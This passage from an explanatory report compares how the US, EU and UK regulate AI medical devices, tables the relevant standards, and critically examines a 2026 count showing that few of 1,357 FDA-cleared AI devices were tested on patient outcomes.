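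*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in an earlier round of comments, the industry group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Congress could settle part of this dispute. In October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

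Uncertainty about the rules also affects which products companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on products outside FDA regulation until the requirements are clearer. Such products may reach patients with less testing than a regulated device would need, so delaying the rules may not make patients safer.

### The European Union

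*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* finds that the American, European and British systems differ most in the proof they require before sale, how they handle software changes and how they organise monitoring after sale. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation governs all three. Its Rule 11 puts most AI diagnostic support tools in class IIa or IIb, according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*. Software belongs in IIb, the higher of these two middle classes, if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a person's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

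For devices in these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence before sale. The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, weighing published research, its own studies and experience with equivalent devices. It must then keep the evaluation up to date, normally by collecting more clinical data after release. For the heart monitor, this follow-up could compare the urgent episodes recorded on each returned patch with those the doctor heard about while the patient was wearing it.

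The regulation requires evidence of clinical benefit instead of the American comparison with a predicate. Its definition of benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker can argue that a more accurate diagnosis is itself the benefit, without showing that patients live longer or avoid hospital. Class III devices usually need a clinical investigation, while makers of class IIa and IIb software can often rely on existing data.

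The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. It treats AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* explains that companies have to comply with both the Act and the device rules.

The Act's human oversight requirement is unusually specific about automation bias. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The hospital has to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover some of what a reader needs to catch an error, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each result or require an experiment showing that reviewers catch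 mistakes. A company could comply on paper with a warning and an override button, although experiments suggest that these would not be enough for reviewers to catch errors reliably.

The 2024 text of the AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the general date of application, but gave AI in regulated products such as medical devices until August 2, 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* gives the 2026 date as the day the full Act applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the date for these products to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company should check the text now in force before planning around these dates. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a later date for the AI Act would not postpone the clinical evaluation.

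### The United Kingdom

British medical device law is based on regulations from 2002, which predate most medical AI. They still place some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. Great Britain also accepts many devices that meet EU requirements, so the evidence for a tool used in a British clinic may have been prepared for a European notified body.

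The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is trying out new approaches before the law changes. In 2024, it started the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products, such as how to test a tool whose output varies. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare in 2026. British and American officials were still discussing how to adapt their frameworks to generative AI at an October 2026 conference, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

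Since June 2025, makers selling devices in Great Britain have had more detailed legal duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

### Which standard fits which study

Regulations usually state what a company must achieve, while standards describe a way to achieve it. A recognised standard is one that a regulator accepts as evidence for part of a submission. The company can use another method but has to justify it. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include in a paper. They have no legal force, although a journal may require them.

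| Kind of study or task | Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy study | STARD-AI | What to report about patients, data, the AI and the reference standard | Voluntary |
| Study of a model that predicts risk | TRIPOD+AI | What to report about building and testing the model, including calibration | Voluntary |
| Software tests | IEC 62304 | How to develop, test and maintain medical software | Recognised by the FDA |
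| Usability test | IEC 62366-1 | How to find and reduce use errors | Recognised by the FDA |
| Early study in live care | DECIDE-AI | What to report about users, errors and workflow | Voluntary |
| Randomised trial | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | What to put in the protocol and the final report | Voluntary |
| Clinical investigation of a device | ISO 14155 | How to plan and run the study, protect participants and handle the data | Recognised by the FDA |
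| Risk management | ISO 14971 | How to identify, reduce and monitor risks | Recognised by the FDA |
| Quality management | ISO 13485 | How a company controls design, production and complaints | Part of US law since February 2026 |

Silent trials have no row because researchers have not yet agreed on a standard method for them.

Several of these documents can apply to the same study. Researchers running a randomised trial of the heart monitor could follow ISO 14155 during the trial and CONSORT-AI when they wrote it up. The trial might also be a legal requirement if a regulator had asked for clinical data. A standard's status can also differ between countries, so a company cannot assume that FDA recognition counts in Europe.

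A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be flawed. A paper could meet every item in STARD-AI while reporting that the same patients appeared in the training and test data. Its results would still be inflated, but readers would know why. By contrast, the SmartEdge diabetes paper doesn't state its tool's sensitivity, so readers have to estimate it from the accuracy and recall figures.

### The count of 1,357 devices

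Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials linked to each AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found registered prospective trials for 34 devices (2.5%), of which 12 had posted results. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centred main outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

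Radiology accounts for much of the low total. Only three of its 1,059 devices had a linked trial, compared with 31 (about 10%) of the 298 devices in other specialties.

The method probably missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues used software to search the FDA's 510(k) summary pages for ClinicalTrials.gov registration numbers, then checked the matches by hand. This would not find a trial whose number the company left out of its summary, or one that began after clearance. Missing the later trials matters most for outcome trials, which a company may not want to pay for until it can sell the product. The team also searched for publications by product name, but researchers do not always use the software's commercial name.

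Other counts, based on companies' own FDA summaries, found more clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covered one specialty. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* and the review *Generalizability of FDA-approved AI-enabled medical devices for clinical use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) covered AI devices in general.

| Review | Devices with some clinical evidence |
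|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues, 1,357 devices | 2.5% linked to a registered trial |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 691 devices | 7.7% reported prospective data, and 0.9% a randomised trial |
| Orthopaedic devices | 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial, and 68.6% an analysis of past patients |
| Windecker and colleagues, 903 devices | 56% reported a clinical study |

The 7.7% represents 53 devices, more than the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found in a list almost twice as long. Many prospective studies therefore seem to be unregistered, or their registration numbers are missing from the summaries. The 2.5% figure doesn't mean that companies sold the other 97.5% without testing them on patients' data. But evidence on outcomes is still scarce. Even if all six randomised trials among the 691 devices had measured patients' health, they would cover fewer than one device in 100.

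The paper's own breakdown lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective, which leaves 30 prospective ones. The researchers included trials whether or not they had published results, so the three devices with patient-centred outcomes may not all have results yet. However, a trial with a different main outcome would not count towards the three even if it also recorded deaths or disability. The Houston stroke trial would be excluded for this reason, because its main outcome was time to treatment. The number of devices with some evidence about patients' health is therefore probably higher than three, but nothing suggests that it is large.

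One defense of the lack of outcome testing is that FDA clearance was never meant to prove benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* notes that a 510(k) clearance means a device is substantially equivalent to an existing product, not that it improves patients' health. An outcome trial would also make little sense for many devices. If software measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray as accurately as a surgeon does, a trial of its effect on deaths would waste money. A hospital could learn most of what it needs to know from an accuracy study and a usability test.

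This reply is convincing for low-risk tools that replace a simple measurement. It is weaker for tools used to decide who gets a referral or how soon a patient sees a doctor, because their value depends on what people do with the result. Accepting the reply also means that hospitals and insurers cannot treat clearance as evidence that a tool is worth buying. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that insurers should link payment to demonstrated benefit, which would place the cost of a trial on products that are claimed to improve health, but not on simple measuring tools.

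One proposal for AI devices has three stages of evidence: tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards. The order is sensible, but fixed sample sizes don't suit every tool. At a prevalence of 1%, a study of 500 people would include about five with the disease, far too few to measure sensitivity.

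The 2,000 people in the final stage would often be too few as well. In the later Nairobi trial, treatment failed in about 2% of patients. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool prevented about 70% of failures. If the trial randomised 20 clinics with 100 patients each, and the intracluster correlation was 0.01, the 2,000 patients would provide only as much information as about 1,000 randomised individually. Regulators would get more useful trials if they required a sample large enough to detect the benefit that the maker claims.
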